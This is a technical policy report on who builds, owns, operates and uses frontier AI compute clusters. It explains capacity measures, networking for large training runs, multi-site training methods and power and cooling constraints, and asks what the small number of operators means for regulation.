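# Who can build and run frontier AI clusters, and what their small number means for controls

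## What a frontier AI cluster is and who operates it

A frontier AI cluster is a very large group of specialised processors at one site, working together to train or run the most capable AI models. The biggest contain hundreds of thousands of processors, need as much electricity as a mid-sized city and cost tens of billions of dollars. A small number of companies, most of them American, have such clusters. This matters for policy because a rule is easier to enforce on ten companies than on ten thousand. But "having" a cluster can mean owning the building, owning the processors, keeping them running or renting them, and at some of the largest sites different companies do these things.

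### Chips, racks and data centers

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the arithmetic in AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, named for their original use). Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and the Chinese company Huawei (Ascend) design their own. A server is a computer that holds several AI chips along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Servers are mounted in racks, tall metal cabinets with their own power supply. Servers and racks are no longer always distinct, since Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 fills a whole rack and connects 72 GPUs as one server.

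A cluster is a set of racks on a network fast enough for their chips to work together on one job. A data center is the building, or group of buildings, that houses the cluster and supplies its electricity and cooling. The research organisation Epoch AI, which estimates the size of large sites from satellite images, permits and company statements, counts buildings as one AI data center if they are near each other (usually within 10 km) and share a hardware owner or facility operator, even if they are not on a common network. A large site may therefore hold several clusters, although some companies plan theirs as one. At Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, fibre is to connect every chip into "one giant machine", according to a press report excerpted in OODA Loop's *At Amazon’s Biggest Data Center, Everything Is Supersized for A.I*.

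Developers want a cluster that works as one machine so that they can train models on it. To train a model, a developer feeds it text or other data in batches and adjusts its billions of internal numbers, called parameters, after each batch. One chip is too slow and has too little memory for this, so the developer splits the work among many. Each group of chips processes its share of the batch and computes how the parameters should change. The groups then combine their results in an exchange called a collective communication, which adds up the changes. Usually, no group can start the next batch until the sum is ready. A training run repeats this exchange for weeks or months, and one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others.

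Serving a finished model is less demanding than training one. Each user's request is independent of the others and needs only the chips that hold one copy of the model, perhaps a single server or rack. The company can put copies in different buildings or on different continents, and if one fails, it loses little more than that copy's capacity.

### How to measure a cluster

Counting chips is misleading because chips differ so much in speed. The usual unit is therefore the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a cluster's capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format that most frontier training uses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the calculation:

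H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the H100's peak speed without sparsity, a technique that skips some of the multiplications. Nvidia's data sheet lists the speed with sparsity, which is twice as high, but frontier training runs mostly don't use sparsity.

Converting chip counts to H100e changes them a good deal. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) counts the roughly 50,000 GB200-series chips in the first building of that Texas site as 127,000 H100e. In Indiana, nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips amount to only 300,000 H100e. The reduction is much larger for the H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese customers to fit within US export controls. An Alibaba site's 213,000 H20s amount to 32,000 H100e, according to a copy of Epoch AI's data that Globaia (2026) published.

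H100e measures a cluster's peak speed, but clusters deliver less than that in practice because chips spend time waiting for data from memory, for messages from other chips and for repairs. Two clusters with the same H100e could therefore finish the same training run weeks apart. A good operator narrows the gap between peak and delivered speed, so H100e can be used to compare operators' hardware but not their skill in running it.

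The other common measure is IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling and other overhead. When Epoch AI knows which chips a site has and how many, it multiplies their number by the power each needs inside its server and adds 14% for the remaining IT equipment. Otherwise, it identifies the cooling units in satellite images and estimates IT power from the heat they could remove. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Many of its H100e figures are subject to the same uncertainty, since it often has to infer the number of chips from the power.

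Press reports usually give a third number, total facility power, which includes the overhead. Epoch AI puts each building at Abilene at 103 MW of IT power and 147 MW in total. The campus's eight buildings therefore have 824 MW of IT power and nearly 1.2 GW of total power, and both figures are used to describe it. AI data centers typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, so neither figure is the site's actual consumption. More power also does not always mean more computing capacity. New Carlisle has more IT power than Abilene (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but about a fifth less computing capacity, because its chips are less efficient.

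In this report, a frontier cluster is a single site with at least 100,000 H100e, a threshold chosen as a working convention. Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, reached it in September 2024 and was then the largest site in Epoch AI's records. The size of the largest site has since doubled about every seven months, and in November 2026 the largest, Colossus 2, had 1,475,000 H100e, nearly fifteen times the threshold. The threshold therefore identifies companies with a site that would have been the world's largest two years ago, and it will have to rise.

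A company's chip count does not show how it uses the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. About half of its capacity over the year went to research and training, and the rest to serving users. One million H100e would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A company can have a frontier cluster and rarely use all of it for one job.

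### Four roles at three sites

A frontier AI cluster involves four roles. The landlord or builder puts up the data center and supplies power and cooling. The chip owner buys the AI chips. The operator keeps the chips, network and system software working from day to day. The user is the AI developer whose models train or run there. Many sources, however, use "operator" to mean the company that looks after the building. Epoch AI uses the word this way when it calls Oracle the "chip owner rather than the facility operator" at Abilene, so Oracle may still run the computers inside.

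The table shows who fills each role at three sites, with Epoch AI's estimates of capacity. The operators listed for Abilene and Colossus 1 are inferred, on the basis that a company that rents out computing normally runs the machines itself.

| Site | Landlord or builder | Chip owner | Operator | User | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Crusoe (builder) | Oracle | Oracle (inferred) | OpenAI | 1,019,000 H100e |
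| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 H100e |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | A converted Electrolux building | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI (inferred) | Anthropic | 276,000 H100e |

Abilene's ownership and operation are the most divided of the three. According to HWSW's *Kukázza közös adatközpont-bővítését az Oracle és az OpenAI*, a Hungarian news report from March 2026, the infrastructure company Crusoe builds and runs the facility. Oracle bought about $40 billion of Nvidia systems for the first phase and planned to lease the site for 15 years, so it is a tenant. Neither HWSW nor Epoch AI names the legal owner of the buildings.

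Because of this division, Oracle depends on another company's cooling to run its chips. Winter weather hit the liquid cooling equipment and caused an outage of several days, which damaged relations between OpenAI and Crusoe, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. The developer can also vary between sites while the chip owner and user stay the same. At the Shackelford site, about 20 km away, Oracle is again to own the chips and OpenAI to use them, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) lists a different developer, Vantage.

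New Carlisle is much simpler, because Amazon holds every role except that of user. It is building the campus itself and filling it with chips of its own design for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Sherwood News reported that Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) bases its figure for current capacity partly on an estimate that two more buildings came into service in October.

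The last role can pass quickly from one company to another, as it did at Colossus 1. The AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, had 100,000 H100e running there little more than four months after construction began in April 2024. In May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement for the site's entire capacity, which Quartz (2026), citing both companies, put at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) assumes that Anthropic was using it by June. If so, Anthropic gained a frontier cluster in about a month without building anything. A developer can rent the skill needed to keep such a site running along with the chips.

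The roles are also shifting at newer sites. At a planned campus in Milam County, Texas, SB Energy, a company owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, builds and owns the facility, while OpenAI controls the design, including the layout of the cluster and the racks. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, drawing on reporting by The Information, attributes this compromise to financing. OpenAI had wanted to build its own data centers, but lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy company such as Oracle signed the lease. By August 2026, OpenAI was signing leases itself (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

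### How many operators are there?

It depends on the role and on the threshold. Epoch AI's site-by-site table has 24 sites at or above 100,000 H100e in mid-June 2026. Eight named companies own the chips at 23 of them: Amazon, CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI. The table gives no owner for the remaining site, in Malaysia. (This count leaves out Alibaba's site, which the June table put at 130,000 H100e and the later data at 32,000. One revised estimate was enough to move a company across the line.)

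Counting users instead of owners also gives eight companies, if we treat Google as the user of its own sites, but only Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI are on both lists. Amazon, CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Oracle appear only as owners of chips, and OpenAI, Anthropic, the coding-software company Cursor and the Emirati company G42 appear only as users. The list of users is less certain because rental deals are often secret. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* (2026), for instance, marks Anthropic's use of that Mississippi site as speculative.

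The number of sites falls quickly as the threshold rises. In November 2026, five sites had more than 750,000 H100e, each with a different chip owner. Two had more than one million, but one of these, Oracle's Abilene site, passes that mark only if its last two buildings are assumed to be running. In September, Oracle had confirmed delivery of six of the eight buildings, which total 764,000 H100e.

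All of these are minimum counts. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%, and most of the sites in it are American. The table also has no column for the operator, meaning the company whose engineers keep the cluster working, so counting chip owners is the nearest substitute. This is probably a good substitute for Amazon or Google, but it is less certain where investors or a developer share ownership of the hardware, as they do at some of xAI's data centers, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

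### The claim to test

The policy argument is that running a frontier cluster takes scarce expertise, so only a few organisations can do it, and governments can therefore reach most frontier AI development by aiming controls at those organisations.

Each step could be wrong even if the others are right. There might be few operators mainly because clusters are expensive, not because expertise is scarce. Epoch AI's cost model puts a site at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and the first building at Abilene, which meets the 100,000 threshold on its own, at $3.9 billion. Most organisations could not pay that however good their engineers were, and OpenAI's trouble with lenders suggests that even a company able to design a cluster may lack the credit to build one. Whether the barrier is money or expertise affects how long the number of operators will stay small. Expertise can spread when employees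 leave, while cost alone would not stop a wealthy state.

The second step is meaningful only if it specifies a role and a threshold, since the counts above range from two to eight or more. The third step holds only if the companies counted are the ones a control needs to reach. For example, a duty on cloud companies to check who their customers are makes sense at New Carlisle, where Amazon runs the chips and Anthropic uses them, but at a site where Meta trains its own models on its own chips, Meta would be checking itself.

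## How the chips are networked to work as one machine

Connecting 100,000 chips to train one model is one of the jobs for which expertise might be scarce. How long the chips spend waiting for each other's results depends on the network hardware, how the developer divides the model among the chips and, at the largest sites, software that the operators wrote themselves.

### One training step

In each training step, each group of chips runs its share of the batch through its own copy of the model and compares the predictions with the words that follow. It then works backwards through the model to compute a gradient, which has one number per parameter showing how that parameter should change to reduce the error. A collective communication called an all-reduce adds up the gradients and gives every group the total. Each group then makes the same change to its copy, so the copies stay identical.

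A training step can't finish until the slowest transfer in the all-reduce does. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports that these slow transfers dominate performance in OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest training jobs. A larger cluster has more transfers in each round, so a slow one is more likely. In one run on 50,000 GPUs, a brief fault in a single optical part serving three of the job's servers slowed the whole job by about a quarter for a minute.

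Developers avoid some of the waiting by overlapping communication with computation. A chip computes the gradients of the last layers first and can start sending them while it computes those of the earlier layers. If the exchange takes less time than the computation, it adds almost no time to training.

### Dividing the model to suit the network

A frontier model is too large for one chip's memory. In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Nishball (2024) estimated that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters and that training it takes up to 10.8 terabytes of memory for the parameters and the records the update rule keeps about them. An H100 has 80 GB, so a single copy of that size would fill 135 of them before counting any intermediate results.

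Developers split a copy of the model across chips in two ways, usually both at once. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the work of every layer. Each holds a slice of the layer's numbers, and the chips have to combine their partial results several times per layer. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the chip that holds the next ones. Running many copies at once on different text is called data parallelism. Many recent models also use expert parallelism, in which alternative sub-networks, or experts, are placed on different chips, and any chip may have to send a piece of text to any other.

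Tensor parallelism needs the fastest network because the chips can do little until the partial results arrive. Pipeline parallelism sends less data, and data parallelism needs only one large exchange per step, much of which can happen while the chips are computing.

AI clusters have two networks of very different speeds. Inside a server, Nvidia's NVLink gives each H100 900 GB/s in total, or 450 GB/s each way. Between servers, each H100 typically has a network card with 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s, each way. The network between servers is about nine times slower. Si, Balaji and colleagues, who built the communication software for Meta's Llama 4 models, put the ratio at about eight in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025).

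Newer hardware has doubled both speeds, so the ratio between them is unchanged. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), which describes the company's Fairwater data centers, gives 1.8 terabytes per second between GPUs within a rack and 800 gigabits per second between racks. More importantly, the fast network now joins 72 chips instead of eight, so developers can spread tensor or expert parallelism over more of them.

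Delay also grows with distance. Compared with a message between GPUs in the same rack, a message at Meta takes 7 times as long to reach another rack in the same section of the building, 15 times as long to reach another section, and 30 times as long to reach another building.

Developers usually keep tensor parallelism inside the server or rack, run pipeline parallelism between nearby servers, and use data parallelism over the longest and slowest connections. Meta's job scheduler uses the network's layout to assign work that needs frequent communication to chips that are as close together as possible.

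### How long an all-reduce takes

The simplest efficient all-reduce arranges the chips in a ring. Suppose there are N chips, each with S bytes of gradients, and each can send B bytes per second to its neighbour. Every chip cuts its gradients into N equal pieces. In each round it sends one piece to the next chip, which adds its own numbers to it. After N − 1 rounds, each chip has the finished total for one piece. Another N − 1 rounds carry the finished pieces around the ring until everyone has all of them. Each round moves S/N bytes per chip, so:

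time = 2(N − 1)/N × S/B

In a large group, (N − 1)/N is almost 1, so the time depends on the amount of data and the speed of the connection, and hardly at all on the number of chips.

For a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, S is 810 GB if each gradient is stored in 2 bytes. At 50 GB/s, the exchange takes about 32 seconds if every chip has to exchange the full set. In one example, Patel and Nishball assume that a whole training step takes 2 seconds, so chips that waited 32 seconds for every exchange would be idle most of the time.

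Splitting each copy of the model across chips solves this. If a copy occupies 128 chips, for example with 8-way tensor parallelism and 16 pipeline stages, each chip holds 6.3 GB of gradients and exchanges them only with the chips that hold the same slice of the other copies. The 128 groups of chips exchange gradients at the same time, each in its own ring, and the exchange takes about 0.25 seconds.

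The formula leaves out the delay before each message arrives, which matters in long rings. Araujo and colleagues measured a delay of about 6.5 microseconds between two GPUs on different switches. A cluster of 100,000 chips has room for about 780 copies of the model. A ring of 780 chips, one from each copy, would lose about 10 milliseconds to delay, compared with 1.3 seconds for a single ring through all 100,000 chips.

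For some exchanges, Meta uses older methods from scientific supercomputing, in which chips swap data with partners at distances that double each round (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), so data can reach 100,000 chips in about 17 rounds. Meta still uses a ring to add up gradients between buildings, because each chip in a ring sends to only one neighbour, which makes congestion easier to avoid.

### What each layer of switches costs

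A cluster of 100,000 chips has about 5 billion pairs, so nobody can run a cable between every pair. Operators connect the chips through layers of switches, which forward data from one port to another.

The number of ports on a switch limits the size of the network. Suppose each switch has k ports and every chip must be able to send at full speed to any other. Each bottom switch then uses half its ports for chips and half for cables to the layer above. A top switch can reach k bottom switches, each serving k/2 chips, so two layers can connect k²/2 chips. By the same reasoning, three layers can connect k³/4.

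| Ports per switch | Chips with two layers | Chips with three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,048 | 65,536 |
| 128 | 8,192 | 524,288 |
| 512 | 131,072 | 33,554,432 |

With 64-port switches, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs a fourth layer. According to Patel and Nishball, going from three layers to four takes a third more transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back at each end of an optical cable. Transceivers use so much power that an InfiniBand switch that draws 747 watts with copper cables can draw 1,500 watts with optical ones.

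Optics are even more expensive over longer distances. The cheapest transceivers reach about 50 metres. Those that reach between 500 metres and 2 km can cost 2.5 times as much, and those for campus links of over 2 km can cost more than ten times as much.

Each extra layer also adds two switches to the longest path, which has three switches in a two-layer network, five with three layers and seven with four. More switches mean more delay and more places where traffic can collide. Conventional Ethernet uses a fixed formula to pick one path for all the packets of a transfer, so two large transfers can end up on the same cable while parallel cables are unused.

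Operators can save money by installing fewer cables in the top layer, which connects sections of the network. In Meta's network for Llama 3, the connections between sections had about 14% of the capacity of those within sections. Meta raised this to about 36% for Llama 4 so that developers had more freedom in where they ran their work.

OpenAI and Microsoft found a way to remove a layer of switches by splitting each 800-gigabit network card into eight 100-gigabit connections and attaching each to a separate network, or plane. A switch with 64 ports at 800 gigabits has 512 at 100 gigabits, so two layers can connect 131,072 chips. Araujo and colleagues calculate that this takes two-thirds as many optical parts and three-fifths as many switches as a three-layer network. But the slower connections are easier to overload, so the operator needs to spread traffic well across all the planes.

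### InfiniBand and Ethernet

InfiniBand is a network technology from scientific supercomputing, and Nvidia is its main supplier. Ethernet is the ordinary data center standard, with many competing suppliers. AI clusters use a variant of Ethernet called RoCE, which lets a network card write directly into another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor.

In 2024 InfiniBand and Ethernet each had advantages. Some InfiniBand switches can add up gradients as they pass through, which in theory doubles the speed of an all-reduce. Nvidia's library for collective communication, NCCL, also works well with InfiniBand out of the box. But InfiniBand switches then had 64 ports of 400 gigabits, while the leading Ethernet switches had 128, so InfiniBand needed a fourth layer of switches to connect 100,000 GPUs and Ethernet did not. Nvidia's next InfiniBand switches had 144 ports, which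 removed that limit, but buyers still depended on one supplier.

Buyers who chose Ethernet could either pay Nvidia more or pay engineers to tune the network. Nvidia's own Ethernet switches, Spectrum-X, came with NCCL support but required expensive Nvidia transceivers. Switches with Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 chip were cheaper and worked with anyone's transceivers, but NCCL was not tuned for them, so the buyer's engineers had to tune it. Patel and Nishball didn't think this would stop any buyer, since a company with $4 billion for a cluster could afford the engineers. If they are right, getting this part of the expertise is mostly a matter of money, but they offered no evidence about how many such engineers were available to hire.

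They also expected all the hyperscalers to switch from InfiniBand to Ethernet. Meta's network for more than 100,000 GPUs, Microsoft's Fairwater sites and the OpenAI clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe all use Ethernet.

Standard RoCE was not good enough for Meta, OpenAI or Microsoft. According to *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (2026), it uses a single path per connection, copes badly with broken links, and has congestion controls that don't work well in large clusters. When it loses a packet, it also resends the packets that came after it. Meta dealt with congestion mainly in its own communication software and with switches that can store large bursts of traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft, together with the chip makers AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia, changed the protocol.

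The MRC protocol spreads the packets of each connection over many paths, typically 128 to 256. Each packet carries the memory address where it belongs, so the receiving network card can store packets in any order. The sender resends only missing packets and moves traffic away from congested paths. If a path loses packets, the sender stops using it within tens of microseconds. OpenAI has used MRC in training runs on 50,000 and 75,000 GPUs.

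It is hard to know how much faster MRC is than RoCE at that scale, because Araujo and colleagues had no large cluster on which to compare them directly. They used small test systems instead, one with 64 GPUs, and they all work for companies that sell or use the technology. The production runs do show that a two-layer Ethernet network can support training at this scale.

MRC also changes what an operator has to know. Designing such a network took experts from five companies, but the companies published the specification under an open licence and built the protocol into network cards from all three chip makers, so a newcomer can buy much of the solution with the hardware. Running the network may also take fewer people than before. Araujo and colleagues wanted very small teams to be able to run several supercomputers, each with many thousands of switches.

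### What Meta and Google built for themselves

Meta's engineers found that NCCL did not scale well to 100,000 GPUs. Before training can start, the GPUs have to locate one another and set up how they will communicate, and some of this work grows with the square of their number. With 96,000 GPUs, start-up took more than four minutes. Beyond about 64,000, so many GPUs tried to connect at once that the system dropped some connections without reporting an error. Large runs restart often, so these delays add up. Meta's version, NCCLX, made start-up up to 11 times faster.

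NCCLX also changed how data moves during training. NCCL first copies data into a buffer, sends it to a buffer on the other chip, and copies it again from there. The copying uses processor time and memory bandwidth that the model needs, and it can double the time for a transfer between two servers. Si and colleagues had the network card take data directly from where the model had put it. The cards could then send so much at once that they flooded the switches, so the team limited how much data could be in transit at any time, with higher limits for longer connections. They also cut NCCL's memory use on each GPU by almost half, from about 10 GB.

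Together, the improvements shortened a training step by up to 12%. That is worth a lot on a cluster that costs billions of dollars, but a company that couldn't match it could still train models. The start-up failures are a more serious barrier because they could prevent a very large run from starting.

Meta's paper has 38 authors, which gives some idea of how many specialists the work took. But the results have spread beyond Meta. It has published the code, and one of the 38, Greg Steinbrecher, is listed among OpenAI's authors on the MRC paper six months later.

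Google instead links each of its TPUs directly to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges join up, a shape called a torus. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes a machine with 4,096 chips in 64 racks. Copper cables connect the 64 chips in each rack as a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. Optical fibres run from the faces of the cube to 48 optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to steer light from one fibre to another.

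The mirrors reflect light, whereas an ordinary switch converts it to electricity and reads the packets. The optical system therefore made up less than 5% of the machine's cost and less than 3% of its power use. Software can reposition the mirrors in milliseconds, so operators can leave out a broken rack or change the shape of the grid to suit a job. Users might put data parallelism along one dimension of the torus and split the model across the other two.

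A torus works well when chips exchange data with their neighbours, but less well when any chip may need to reach any other. In a torus of 1,024 chips, arranged 8 × 8 × 16, a message may need 16 hops. Google has kept the torus for its newest training chip, the TPU 8t, and now connects 9,600 of them this way (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). For the related chip that mainly serves models, Google chose a layout that needs at most seven hops among 1,024 chips.

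To connect more than 9,600 chips, Google uses a network similar to OpenAI's and Microsoft's. This network, Virgo, has two layers of switches and several planes, and connects up to 134,000 TPU 8t chips. Few companies could copy Google's torus, because Google designed the chips, the optical switches and the software to fit each other. But a newcomer doesn't need to copy it as long as Nvidia or Broadcom will sell it the parts for the kind of network OpenAI and Microsoft use.

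### Training across several sites

Meta already trains across buildings. It connects the switches of nearby data centers directly, so that their GPUs belong to one network. Connecting distant cities is a greater step. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*

Light takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to cover 700 miles of fibre, more than 800 times the delay that Araujo and colleagues measured between GPUs in one cluster. The longer delay rules out tensor parallelism across that distance but hardly matters for data parallelism, which requires only one exchange per step.

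The sites also need relatively little bandwidth between them, because each can add up its own gradients and send only the total. For the 405-billion-parameter model, two sites would each send the other 810 GB per step. Doing this in one second takes about 6.5 terabits per second in each direction, or about as much as the network connections of eight Fairwater GPUs can carry. Long-distance capacity costs far more than cables inside a building, but a company that can afford a frontier cluster can probably afford it. Microsoft added more than 120,000 miles of fibre in the US in one year.

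So far, the companies have published more about these networks' capabilities than about their actual use. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites" that supports one training job. According to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*, Google can join more than a million TPU 8t chips in several data centers into one training cluster, and Google Cloud expects speed to rise almost in proportion to the number of chips. Neither company's announcement gives the size or speed of an actual run across distant sites.

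If these networks work as described, a company's largest site no longer limits the size of its training runs. That would help companies that already own several large sites and the fibre between them, but it would not by itself increase the number of companies able to do frontier training.

A second approach, called DiLoCo (for "distributed low-communication"), could allow more companies to take part. It avoids the need for an exchange at every step. Each site, or learner, starts from the same parameters θ and trains alone on its own data for H steps, often a hundred or more. The learners then compare where they started with where they ended:

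Δ = average over all learners of (θ at the start − θ after H steps)

They treat Δ as a gradient, use it to update the shared parameters, and start again from there. Exchanging data every H steps instead of every step cuts total traffic by a factor of H.

Among the works considered here, Google's develop the method furthest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the learners no longer wait for each other. A central program collects updates from whichever learners are ready, one piece of the model at a time, and the others catch up later. This uses about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism. It also lets the learners use different generations of chips and keeps a failure in one from stopping the rest.

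The method barely reduced model quality. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens (pieces of words), averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 with ordinary training. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) had criticized most earlier work for comparing only prediction error and reporting little about performance on practical tasks. Google's results partly address that criticism. In Google's tests, which went up to 9 billion parameters, the loss in quality also did not grow with model size.

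Those models are still tiny by frontier standards. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10²² operations. SemiAnalysis's estimate for GPT-4, a 2023 model, is 700 times as high, and its estimate for a 100-day run on 100,000 H100s is 20,000 times as high. Google's experiments used at most thousands of real chips, and the millions of chips in its paper are simulated.

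Training over ordinary internet connections is harder. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on eight learners and calculates how busy the chips would be with connections of 100 megabits per second. If the learners exchanged data every 100 steps, the chips would work only 36% of the time. Exchanging every 1,000 steps would raise this to 85%, but it made the model much worse at predicting text, increasing its perplexity from 18.65 to 28.17 (lower is better). The researchers chose a small model because each device had to hold a full copy, so 1.5 billion parameters is not an upper limit for training over the internet.

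Bandwidth becomes a bigger obstacle as models grow. Suppose eight sites trained the 405-billion-parameter model in 10-second steps and exchanged data every 100 steps, or about every 17 minutes. Each exchange would take more than three hours at 1 gigabit per second. It would take less than two minutes at 100 gigabits per second, a speed that a data center can buy but a household can't. The method therefore looks better suited to a few medium-sized data centers than to thousands of volunteers.

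These data centers would still need as many chips in total as a single large one, so DiLoCo doesn't reduce the cost or scarcity of chips. But it makes the size of a site a less reliable guide to who can train a large model. Eight companies with 12,500 H100e each would together have 100,000 H100e, but a rule that applied only to sites above that size would cover none of them.

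## Power and cooling

Patel and Nishball estimated in 2024 that a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 MW of IT power. Each GPU draws 700 watts, the rest of its server adds about 575 watts per GPU, and storage, switches and other equipment add roughly another tenth. A year's electricity would cost $124 million, or about 3% of the servers' $4 billion cost. Getting enough power in one place is therefore a bigger problem than paying for it, and in 2024 no single data center building had the capacity for a new 150 MW cluster.

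Meta's engineers now consider electricity a tighter limit than chip supply. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how they planned and run a 150 MW site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs in five buildings. That is about 210,000 H100e at the conversion rate for Abilene's chips.

### From the grid to the chip

A large site takes power from a high-voltage transmission line, its own generators (often gas turbines), or both. High voltage saves energy because the same power needs less current, and the heat lost in a cable grows with the square of the current. Transformers in the site's substation lower the voltage, and switchgear (heavy switches and circuit breakers) divides the supply among the buildings.

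The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries carry the load from the moment the grid fails until backup generators start. Distribution units feed the power to rows of racks, and converters in the racks and servers lower the voltage further. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical chain that starts at 13,800 volts and ends at about 1 volt in the processor.

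Every device in the power supply chain has its own limit. Each of Meta's buildings has 12 main switchboards, each rated at around 3 MW. These feed power panels that can each supply up to 197.5 kW to the racks. Meta used to plan for 2.5 MW of computing per main switchboard. For this cluster it planned for 2.7 MW and left 0.3 MW for cooling, although on hot days cooling briefly needs more than planned.

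Some of a site's power can never be used because racks of different types load its switchboards unevenly. A training job that uses the whole site can run its GPUs only as fast as the most heavily loaded switchboard allows, which leaves 5–10% of the site's power unused. Moving the GPU racks to even out the load would mean laying the optical fibre again.

Racks are outgrowing the traditional 48-volt wiring. At that voltage, a 120 kW rack needs 2,500 amperes, and the 1 MW racks now in development would need about 20,000. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong et al., 2026) describes a move to 800 volts of direct current, which reduces the current by a factor of almost 17. According to Nvidia, this takes 45% less copper than distributing alternating current at 415 volts. But direct current is harder to interrupt in a fault because, unlike alternating current, it doesn't fall to zero many times a second.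 Electricians who know ordinary data centers will have to learn different protection methods.

### Fitting more chips into the same power

With a fixed supply of power, an operator can run fewer chips at full speed or more chips a little slower. Ardestani and colleagues chose the power limit per GPU that gives the most computing for the whole site:

site output = (site power ÷ power per GPU, including its share of other equipment) × output per GPU

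They estimated that lowering each GPU's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce its output by 5% and its power use by 17%. The site's total output would rise by 14% if GPUs were its only equipment, but it would rise by only 9% because each added GPU also needs processors, network cards and switches, whose power use does not fall.

Meta had to make this decision 6 to 12 months before the chips were generally available, using simulations and limited data from the supplier. It planned for 960 watts, which left room for about 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000. The network's switches and other constraints reduced the final number to about 83,000. Once the chips were running, engineers compared the racks' power readings with those from an oscilloscope and sensors on the power panels, and found that the racks' readings were too high. They raised the limit to 1,020 watts, which made training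 2–3% faster.

Software now monitors the remaining margin. A main switchboard breaker can carry short peaks but trips after about a minute at 15% over its limit. Meta's program Dimmer averages the load over seven seconds and, when a device gets close to 97% of its limit, slows the GPUs that the device supplies. Where possible, it avoids slowing the largest training jobs, because a single slow GPU sets them back the most. A server that loses contact with Dimmer automatically returns to a safe limit.

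Ardestani and colleagues credit these steps together with about 14% more output than the site would have had at 1,200 watts per GPU. Most of that gain was estimated by the simulation, since Meta did not build the alternative. Still, an extra 10,000 GPUs' worth of work from the same grid connection is valuable when a new connection can take years.

### Why a 120 kW rack needs liquid cooling

Almost all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. Traditional server racks use 7–10 kW and AI racks 30–100 kW or more, according to *Electricity Demand and Grid Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2025). Nvidia's 72-GPU rack uses about 120 kW. The amount of coolant it needs follows from a simple balance:

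heat = flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

A litre of water absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules for each degree Celsius it warms. If the water leaves the rack 10 °C warmer than it entered, each litre carries away 42 kilojoules. A 120 kW rack produces 120 kilojoules of heat per second, so it needs 2.9 litres per second, or about 170 litres a minute. A garden hose supplies perhaps a tenth of that, but an ordinary pipe and pump can supply the full amount.

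A cubic metre of air absorbs only about 1.2 kilojoules per degree. Even with a 15 °C rise, the rack would need 6.6 cubic metres of air every second, compared with 0.44 for an 8 kW rack. If the rack front is 0.6 metres wide and 2.2 metres high, the air would have to move through it at 5 metres per second on average, and much faster in the gaps between components. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of the flow, so pushing 15 times as much air through the same rack would take more than 3,000 times the power.

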